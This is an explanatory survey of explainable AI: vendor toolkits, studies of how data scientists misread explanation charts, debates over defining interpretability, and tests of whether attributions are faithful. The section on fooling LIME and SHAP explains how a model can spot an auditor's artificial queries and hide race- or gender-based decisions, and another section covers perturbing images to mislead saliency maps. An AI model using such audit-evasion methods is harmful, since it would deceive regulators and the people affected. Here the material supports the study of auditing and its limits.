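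The program trains the model by cycling repeatedly through the features, adjusting the contribution of one at a time in steps so small that the order of the features doesn't matter. This produces a chart for each feature, such as a curve of how the prediction changes with age. A person can follow a model with ten such charts, but probably not one with several hundred.

### What the companies hoped to gain

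Google's main reason for offering explanation tools was that customers were reluctant to use AI they did not understand. Tracy Frey of Google Cloud said many organizations were abandoning AI projects because they could not adequately document how their models worked (Vizard, 2019, *Google Rises to AI Explainability Challenge*). *Why you need to explain machine learning models* (Lakshmanan, 2021), a Google Cloud post, called explainable AI essential to the widespread adoption of AI.

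Frey (2019) announced the cloud service in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, which included praise from data or technology managers at four companies. Frey introduced the companies as looking forward to using the service, so their praise is better evidence of demand than of whether the explanations worked.

Frey also acknowledged that the attributions reflect patterns the model found in the data, not fundamental relationships in the world. If a model counts a recent job change against an applicant, this doesn't prove that changing jobs makes people default. DevClass, a news site for software developers, thought the service would really make sense only to the people building the models.

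Regulation was another reason for these toolkits, especially in finance. Nori and colleagues listed regulatory compliance among the uses of their toolkit, along with debugging. A large financial regulator asked IBM to help it decide how to update its rules on explaining AI models. According to Arya and colleagues in 2021, existing rules often kept banks from using more accurate models. IBM would presumably benefit if regulators accepted its methods, because banks could then buy more complex AI.

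IBM built its free toolkit into Cloud Pak for Data, a commercial platform, and used it as the basis for a paid library with added algorithms and support. Google offered attributions for models that customers hosted on its cloud.

### Who actually saw the explanations

Most of these reasons involve people outside the team that builds a model, such as customers and regulators. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues found in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) that explanations rarely reached the people affected by a model's decisions.

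"Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment" (2020) draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organizations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why their models performed poorly. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organizations, described how their organizations used explanations. Feature attributions were the most common type, usually based on Shapley values. None of the interviewees reported using global explanations outside research.

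The explanations were mainly for the engineers and data scientists who had built the model. Of the eight uses the researchers listed, five were for engineers and three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who work with a model's output. These specialists fit DARPA's idea of an end user, but none of the eight uses was mainly for the people affected by the decisions.

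The interviewees had practical reasons for this:

- Explanations often disagreed with experts' understanding, sometimes because the model had picked up a misleading correlation.
- Some methods were too slow to give customers an answer in real time.
- It was hard to find counterfactuals that were possible in real life.
- Explanations could reveal private information about the model or its training data.

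One company used Shapley values to help financial institutions explain credit decisions. Loan officers and customer support staff could consult the values. Applicants did not see them directly, but the company hoped they eventually would. An explanation would look something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An applicant could not act on this, and she might reasonably ask whether the bank was allowed to consider her age.

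An insurer tried to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept returning the same extreme customers, who were unlike any of the drivers asking.

Bhatt and colleagues did not choose a representative sample. Among the organizations that used explanations, most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, and about a third of the interviewees worked for nonprofits, including universities. Such organizations probably care more than most companies about explaining decisions to the public, which makes the finding more convincing. But the interviews took place by 2019, when most of the toolkits were new, so they don't show whether the toolkits later changed anything.

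### Experts who misread the charts

If engineers were the main users, it matters whether they understood the explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then planted six such problems in a census dataset and a model trained on it. They asked 11 other data scientists at a large technology company to examine the model using either InterpretML's glassbox models or SHAP.

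On average, each person noticed only 2.5 of the six problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work well, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

For another problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing data. The charts showed a spike at 38, but only four people questioned it. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the software partly because it was publicly available and popular.

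The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw genuine charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. The people with false charts had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions about the data, the model or the software. Overall, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not to deploy.

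People using the glassbox models read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP. Three of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML, so they had a stake in this result, although they had announced their comparisons in advance. The two groups also had different underlying models, which were similarly accurate.

The study shows that these tools can give skilled people unjustified confidence. It had no comparison group without an explanation tool, so it doesn't show that people would have done better without one. The four who questioned the spike at 38 might have missed it in a table of numbers. Experience seems to help, since the more experienced data scientists were less easily misled. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and likewise found that experts used such tools cautiously,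 while novices were led by curiosity.

The charts were part of the problem. *Summarize with Caution* (2022), a Microsoft paper, calls the global rankings in SHAP and InterpretML "makeshift". The software ranks features by averaging the size of each one's attributions across all the training cases, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

In the loan example, if the four types of applicant are equally common, this gives 12.5 for income and 7.5 for debt. For the applicant with 70 points, whom the bank refused, income adds 11.25 points and debt takes away 8.75. But a manager who saw only the first two figures could easily conclude that the bank mostly refuses people because of low income.

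### The toolkits in 2026

Google is closing its cloud explanation service, which became Vertex Explainable AI. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the company stopped adding features on 16 March 2026 and will shut the service down on 16 March 2027. The What-If Tool has an open-source version, so it doesn't depend on the service. A few years earlier, Google Cloud's *Explainable AI* page offered the tool both as open source and as part of the company's paid platform.

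In September 2020 the LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI software and has more than 50 corporate and university members, accepted IBM's toolkit as an incubator project. Other organizations can therefore help run it, but the foundation's support doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep the code up to date.

InterpretML and Captum are also open source, so anyone with a copy can keep using them even if their developers stop supporting them. Customers of a cloud service lose access when the company shuts it down. A bank that uses Google's service to explain its refusals has to replace it by March 2027. The replacement may use a different baseline or handle missing features differently, so the bank could end up giving applicants different reasons even though its lending model has not changed.

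## Did researchers agree on what counts as an explanation?

Researchers had disagreed about the purpose of an explanation since before DARPA's program began, and whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose. Most of the data scientists who misread InterpretML's charts were confident that they had understood them, so a researcher who asked only for their opinion would have concluded that the charts explained the model well.

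Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word. He presented the paper in June 2016 at the New York workshop where Goodman and Flaxman presented their claim about the GDPR. After surveying the literature, he concluded that the word had no clear definition and that claims that models were interpretable were only "quasi-scientific". He rejected the alternative, that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down.

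### Five motives behind one word

Researchers usually score a model by comparing its outputs with the right answers. Lipton reasoned that people who still want an interpretation after seeing the score must want something the score doesn't measure. He found five such motives in the literature. The examples below are invented and use the bank.

| Motive | What someone might ask | What could answer it |
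|---|---|---|
| Trust | Can we leave decisions to the model? | A record of which cases it gets wrong |
| Causality | Do job changes make people default? | An experiment, since the model only suggests the idea |
| Transfer | Will it still work in a recession? | Tests under different conditions |
| Informativeness | What else should the officer know about this applicant? | Similar past applicants |
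| Fairness | Does it discriminate, and can she contest the result? | Error rates by group, and reasons that she can dispute |

Nothing in the third column serves all five purposes, and a feature attribution doesn't fully serve any of them.

LIME's developers and DARPA both emphasized trust as their motive, and Lipton argued that trust needs its own definition. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, a reassuring but false explanation would do. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose the loan officer and the model each misjudge 10 applications in 100. If they misjudge the same 10, the bank can leave the decisions to the model without adding errors. If the officer would have judged the model's 10 correctly, she should keep checking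 it. So wanting users to trust a model doesn't settle what its explanations should achieve.

Lipton also separated the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable. Some concern the model itself, which he called transparency, and he distinguished three kinds:

- *Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning.
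- *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

A model can have one of these without the others. Researchers understand well how a linear model with thousands of features is trained, but nobody could work through its calculation by hand, and a small neural network might be easier to follow. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. Even a single weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes data on which patients are old or have weak immune systems.

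The other properties belong to post-hoc explanations. Lipton pointed out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency, so if we call people interpretable, it is only because they explain their decisions afterward. Those explanations can be false. He cited reports that college admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised discrimination. Developers who tune explanations to please users could also produce plausible falsehoods, deliberately or not.

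In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016), Zachary Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to choose a definition first. They can demonstrate transparency directly, but for a post-hoc explanation they should state its purpose and show evidence that it serves that purpose. He didn't say what evidence would be good enough.

### Three levels of testing

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They complained that researchers mostly relied on knowing it when they saw it as evidence that a model was interpretable.

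Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a system needs explanations only when people can't fully write down what they want from it, which they called incompleteness. Software that sorts mail by postal code works well without explanations. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as a 20 percent chance that a borrower will default, which a bank can handle with arithmetic. But if the bank wants to lend fairly and can't list everything that fairness requires, an explanation might reveal what the list left out, while a score won't.

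They proposed three levels of testing, which resemble the levels in DARPA's plan:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, or part of it. Loan officers would judge applications with the explanations, and the researchers would compare the results with those of officers who got explanations from a colleague.
- **Human-grounded:** lay people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter it.
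- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list.

The third level costs the least, but it depends on evidence from the other two. For example, cutting a list from nine rules to five is an improvement only if someone has shown that people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this level mainly for types of model that had already been tested on people, but also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

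To find out which stand-ins work, they imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a measure of performance in each cell. A program could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the results. In the simplest form,

$$M_{tm}\approx\sum_k u_{tk}\,v_{mk}$$

where $M_{tm}$ is how well method $m$ works for task $t$, $u_{tk}$ is how much the task needs factor $k$, and $v_{mk}$ is how much the method supplies. Suppose the factors are speed and a view of the whole model. A short rule list supplies 0.8 of the first and 0.3 of the second. A doctor at the bedside needs 0.9 and 0.1, so the predicted result is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. A scientist who has days to study the model needs 0.1 and 0.9, and the same list gets only 0.35.

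Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that filling the table would be expensive, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. Experiments on DARPA's common problems could have filled a small part of it, but the program dropped those problems. Later researchers used parts of the proposal. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) offered formal axioms for judging explanations without human subjects. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) started from the factors, so that designers would find out what a task needs before choosing an algorithm.

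### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller, a computer scientist in Melbourne, thought that researchers were neglecting what other disciplines already knew about explanation. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and highlighted four findings.

The first is that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the other. "Because he was hot" explains why Mr. Jones opened the window instead of leaving it shut, but not why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. The refused applicant may want to know why the bank didn't approve her, and the answer is her debt. If she wants to know why it refused her this year after approving her last year, the answer may be that the bank raised its cutoff.

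People also tend to pick one or two causes that are unusual, recent or under someone's control, and they rarely expect a complete list. The third finding is that statistics satisfy people less than causes do. An applicant told that "three in ten applicants like you default" would still ask why those applicants default.

Finally, explanation is a conversation in which the explainer has to keep track of what the other person already knows. Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it chose "spider" instead of "beetle" and learns that it counted eight legs. The user then asks why it didn't choose "octopus", and the program answers that it only classifies arthropods.

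*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) reports that the finding about contrast inspired many researchers to work on counterfactual explanations. But these findings describe the explanations people ask for and accept, which may not be true of the model. In one experiment that Miller's group cited, people preferred simpler explanations to more likely ones. A developer who copies human habits of explanation could therefore produce the plausible falsehoods that Lipton feared. Miller's group even suggested that simple explanations that people accept may be more useful if the main goal is trust.

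*Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) has a title that refers to a book about programmers who design software for themselves. The paper accused most AI researchers, including Miller and his colleagues, of doing the same with explanations. The three checked the reading list of the 2017 IJCAI workshop on explainable AI. Of its 23 papers, 17 were about the subject, 14 of those presented something that could be tested, and four of those had tested it on people. One of the four was the LIME paper, which Miller and his colleagues praised although it cited no social science on explanation.

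### Can a definition settle it?

Miller recommended a formal definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of facts caused an outcome if the facts and the outcome are both real, changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller set meets these two conditions. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applied causal models of this kind to questions with a contrast, such as why one thing happened rather than another.

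The definition gives exact answers for the small loan model used earlier. High debt alone caused the bank to refuse the applicant with 70 points, while low income and high debt together caused it to refuse the applicant with 50. But with the lower cutoff of 55, either change would get the second applicant the loan, so low income and high debt are two separate causes, and the definition doesn't determine which one the bank should tell him about. This is the same selection problem that Charles River's team failed to automate.

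The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubted that the field needed a definition. According to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's summary in *What is Interpretability?* (2020), she argued that the search for one is misguided because it treats transparency as the only solution to the problems with opaque models, when there are others. Interpretability is a means, and people can often reach the same ends without it. ProPublica, for example, found the racial gap in COMPAS's errors without seeing the formula.

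This argument is strong for goals that someone can measure across many cases, such as accuracy or equal error rates. It is weaker when nobody knows what to measure, as with the asthmatics in Caruana's pneumonia data, which is the incompleteness Doshi-Velez and Kim described. The refused applicant also can't learn from statistics on thousands of people what to dispute in her own file.

Erasmus and colleagues agreed that other solutions exist but thought researchers still had to untangle "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable". They argued that neural networks are already explainable, because complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation. On one traditional account, for example, to explain something is to deduce it from laws and facts, and a longer deduction is still a deduction. They proposed that interpreting means turning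 one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation can cover all or part of the original, concern one case or the whole model, and match the original exactly or approximately. By this definition, LIME would be a local, approximate interpretation.

This definition makes the vocabulary clearer, but it sets a lower standard for "explainable" than DARPA or the refused applicant wanted. A printout of every weight and calculation in the bank's network would count as an explanation, though the EU's highest court has since ruled that a complicated formula is not enough.

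Other philosophers judged explanations by their purpose. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defended XAI for putting understandable explanations ahead of complete ones, even if there is no fuller explanation behind them that is faithful to the network's calculations. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), on medical AI, treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it might prevent a model from working on new patients or worsen the decisions doctors make with it. That is closer to Lipton's advice, because researchers can test for both problems.

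### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Eight years after Miller's complaint, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to measure whether the field had acted on it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) describes how they worked with a librarian to search Scopus and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Of these, 253 also used a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested explanations on people, which is 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

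The reported share is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words like "user" or "human" next to words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not for "user study" or "participants", which are probably the most common terms for such experiments. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent, but the error could be larger.

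In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) searched five years of papers from nine leading conferences, using terms that included "user study" and "participant", and found 97 that tested explanations on people. If the count of 128 were complete, those nine conferences could account for about three quarters of all such tests in a decade of research, which is hard to believe.

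Rong and colleagues surveyed only papers that had tested on people, so their survey can't show what share of all papers in the field had. Other surveys can give that share for narrower groups of papers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* covered papers from leading AI conferences, and Wells and Bednarz (2021) covered work on explanations for reinforcement learning.

| Survey | Papers covered | Tested on people |
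|---|---|---|
| Miller, Howe and Sonenberg | 14 from a workshop reading list | 4 (29 percent) |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 8 (32 percent) |
| *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* | 300 from leading conferences | About 20 percent |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in Scopus | At least 128 (0.7 percent) |

The search terms probably explain part of the gap between the last two rows. Scopus also includes many papers by specialists who apply SHAP to their own data and who have less reason to test a method than its inventors do. The true share for the whole field is probably between 1 and 20 percent. None of these surveys used the same method at two dates, so they don't show whether the share rose after the criticism.

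Other details suggest that it didn't rise much. Nearly half of the 237 papers that used the language of human testing reported no human test of the explanations. Some researchers had only compared their output with labels that people had written earlier, and others argued that their method was explainable by design. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, and five of those eleven reported no test on people either. (Suh and colleagues themselves wrote that none of the papers on Miller's list had tested on people, although his appendix marks several that had.)

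The tests that researchers did run were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants. Some researchers asked people little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Others compared the method's explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors. Many recruited college students to stand in for pilots or doctors. Rong and colleagues found larger experiments, with up to 1,250 participants, but studies with medical experts had as few as five radiologists. They also found that the studies still drew very little on psychology or the social sciences.

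Lipton's question about trust was also still open. Of the 97 papers, 31 measured trust, but in different ways. Some researchers asked people to rate a statement such as "I trust the system's recommendation". Others recorded how often people followed the model's output, so a participant who always followed it would count as highly trusting even if she had given that statement the lowest rating.

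## Do post-hoc explanations describe what the model really does?

Experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them, but people usually can't tell whether it is faithful to what the model does. The refused loan applicant has no way to compare the bank's letter with the bank's model. From 2017 on, researchers therefore tested the popular methods in other ways. They altered networks and inputs to see whether the explanations changed when they should, built a deceptive model to see whether an explanation would expose it, compared methods with each other, and worked out mathematically what a feature attribution can reveal.

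### Scrambling the network

Before training, a neural network's weights are random, so it has learned nothing for an explanation to reveal. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of objects and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end. After each step, they made new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. A map that hardly changes can't show what the network has learned.

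Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because it gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version that Grad-CAM's inventors made to recover fine detail, failed for the same reason.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the bird in one photo was still recognizable in the attribution map, but the signs of the attributions had changed, so pixels that had counted for the label could now count against it. The shape survives because the method multiplies by the input. Likewise, a white digit on a black background will still stand out in a picture that shows only the size of the attributions, even if the network is random.

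In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. A network can memorize shuffled labels, but it then does no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero for such a network. The researchers pointed out that the method's maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" can easily mistake the outline for the reason the model chose that label.

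Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of photos had affected the result. If a photo contains one centered object, a random network may respond mainly to that object, and a correct map of the trained network would highlight it too. The maps of the two networks would then match even if the method worked perfectly.

Yona and Greenfeld made new tasks to avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from a certain group. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They presented these results as example maps, so readers have to judge them by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, one clear case is enough to show that guided backpropagation isn't just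 an edge detector. For ordinary photos, a sensible-looking map still doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticized the test, showing that uninformative maps easily get high scores because a map of random dots would be different every time. The strongest signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong when the upper layers are scrambled, so even a faithful map should change only partly. The paper concluded that the test can't be used to rank explanation methods.

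These objections limit the test but don't make it useless. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues had hoped it would lead to stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

Developers of new methods have used the scrambling test to check their maps. The maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) passed it and a more demanding test called remove-and-retrain, in which researchers delete the pixels that the maps rank highest from the training photos and train a new network on what is left. If the maps are right, the new network's accuracy should drop sharply. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the scrambling test to check the maps of a newer type of image network.

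### Same label, different map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou kept the network fixed and altered its input photos. They took 512 photos that the network had labeled correctly and searched for changes too small for a person to notice that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the label. They could make the map for a photo of a trailer truck highlight the cloud above it. A doctor who used such a map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong place, even though the diagnosis had not changed.

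Random noise of the same strength as the attacks was enough to disturb the details of the maps. On average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so it matters less to a user who only wants to know roughly which areas the network relied on. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three main methods to attack.

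The explanation is in how the slopes change as the input moves:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

$S$ is the score for the label, $x$ is the photo and $\delta$ is a small change to the photo. $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure how much each slope changes when each input changes. In the loan model, the slope for income is $20+10d$, so changing the debt level by 0.01 changes the slope by only 0.1. But a photo has tens of thousands of pixels, and an attacker can change each one slightly in the direction that alters the slopes most, so the small effects add up. This attack is impossible on a linear model because its slopes are the same everywhere.

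Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two photos, and the maps differ because the network is fragile. This is a good defence of the methods' faithfulness, but the doctor can still learn little from a correct map of one photo about how the network responds to nearly identical ones.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

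In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested whether a company could hide a model's discrimination from a regulator. In their scenario, the company must let the regulator examine the model, but the regulator can only run LIME or SHAP on it and can't see inside.

LIME and SHAP both run a model on altered cases, many of which are unrealistic, like the high earners with high debt in the earlier example. The researchers found that a program can often tell these artificial cases from real ones, so they built a model that discriminates when a case looks real and uses a harmless feature when it looks artificial. The explanations from LIME and SHAP mostly reflect the harmless behavior.

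The test used three datasets, with models that decided real cases purely by race or gender. The last two columns of the table give the share of new cases in which the explanation no longer ranked race or gender first.

| Data | What decided real cases | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants with COMPAS scores | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
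| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the disguise used two harmless features instead of one, it worked in only 67 percent of the COMPAS cases and 71 percent of the community cases. This is because SHAP's shares must add up to the gap between the model's output and the average output for a comparison set of cases, so they tend to spread over several features. The models built to fool SHAP also departed from the purely discriminatory rule in 9 to 25 percent of cases. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator who ran both would have caught some of them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a variant of the two methods meant to resist the attack.

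This is strong evidence that a clean LIME or SHAP report doesn't show that a model is fair. It is weaker evidence about honest developers, who have no reason to build such a disguise, though their models may also behave oddly on cases unlike those in the training data. The disguise doesn't hide the model's decisions, so a regulator who counted approvals by gender, much as ProPublica counted errors by race, would still see the discrimination.

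### When two methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree even without an attacker. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who regularly used these methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

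The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method's top three features for a refusal are debt, income and a missed payment, while another's are a missed payment, debt and a job change. Two features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. On short news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features was higher, but the data had only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three. On photos, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used large patches of the image as features. Integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient, which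 both rate single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The 70-point applicant's Shapley values are 20 for income and 0 for debt, because they explain how her score differs from the 50-point applicant's. The plain gradient gives 20 for each, because it measures how her score would respond to a slight change in income or debt. But a person who sees only the two conflicting charts has to choose between them.

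In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between explanations in five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting charts. When people saw a disagreement and SHAP was one of the options, they chose it 67 percent of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33 percent) and that its chart fit their intuition better (32 percent). The second reason is worrying because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something absurd should look wrong, and people who choose by intuition will reject it.

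Of the 14 participants who had met conflicting explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two mentioned measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper combines the first two groups to report that 86 percent chose arbitrarily or had no answer, but this figure is very imprecise because it rests on only 14 people.

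*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, for example when both query the model on unrealistic cases.

### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer some important questions, so a better method of the same kind may not solve these problems.

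The theorem concerns questions about changes near a particular case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. It covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The shares these methods assign to features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Also, if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

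A model with a single feature shows the problem. The baseline is an income of 20,000, and the applicant earns 40,000:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 50 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 60 | 80 |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 70 | 70 |
| 41,000 | 71 | 69 |

Income is the only feature, so it must get the whole 20-point difference in both models. Earning more would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, but she can't tell from "income: +20" which model she faces. Explanations can also differ when two models behave identically near the applicant. A third model could match model A for all incomes above 35,000 but give 65 points at the baseline. It would give the applicant and people with similar incomes the same scores as model A, yet income's share would be 5 instead of 20.

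Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs always exist if the model can be complex enough, which neural networks easily are, and if the baseline includes cases outside the small range that the user is asking about. Any rule for reading the attribution then satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is how often the rule is guaranteed to be right when the score rises with income, and sensitivity is how often it is guaranteed to be right when the score doesn't. If a rule is right at least 70 percent of the time for every model whose score rises with income, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 30 percent of the time for the others. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "rising" 70 percent of the time would do equally well.

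A worst-case guarantee is weak evidence about typical models, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result matters less in practice because each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely need to know what one pixel does.

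The theorem doesn't rule out every use of these methods. They all give the right answer for linear models, and a plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. The theorem also doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about how an output differs from a baseline, and income does account for 20 points of that difference in both models.

The simplest way around the theorem is to run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, with more than 90 percent reliability and no false alarms, whether any of ten features affects a reasonably smooth model. A bank that wants to tell an applicant whether more income would help can raise the income in her file and look at the score. This also matters legally, because the EU's highest court has suggested telling people how a change in their data would have led to a different result, and SHAP values are a poor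 guide to that kind of question.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributing a model's output to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and recommends attributing it to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if debt and missed payments carry nearly the same information, a bank could train two equally accurate models that rely on different ones. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the paper's definitions, but not that a bank needs all three properties.

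### Finding faults with an imperfect explanation

Defenders of post-hoc methods can point out that an explanation doesn't have to be exact to be useful. LIME drew students' attention to the snow behind the wolves, and Grad-CAM revealed that a network was telling doctors from nurses partly by their hair. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes this view and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and testing a model.

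This defence works well when someone can follow up, as Grad-CAM's developers did by changing their training photos. If the map had been misleading, they would have wasted some time. The defence is much weaker when an explanation reveals no problem, because the model could be sound, the method could have missed a fault, or somebody could have hidden it. It also doesn't help the refused applicant, who can't test the bank's model.

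Even when explanations were used to find faults, the best demonstrations involved problems that the researchers had planted or could easily recognize. Developers would most need explanations to detect misleading correlations that nobody knows about, but *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 paper in which Adebayo and three colleagues warned that post-hoc explanations may be ineffective for this.

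### Explanations from language models

Language models such as those behind chatbots can write their own explanations in fluent prose. The fluency makes these explanations easy to believe, but nobody can check them directly against the model's calculation, so researchers have to use indirect tests.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its own answers help an observer predict its behavior. The observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and then predicts its answer to a closely related question. A faithful explanation should improve these predictions, and the paper reports that the model's explanations do. This is encouraging, and it is the kind of understanding that DARPA wanted users to have. But an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer, just as the Rutgers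 team's examples could lead people to the right label for the wrong reason.

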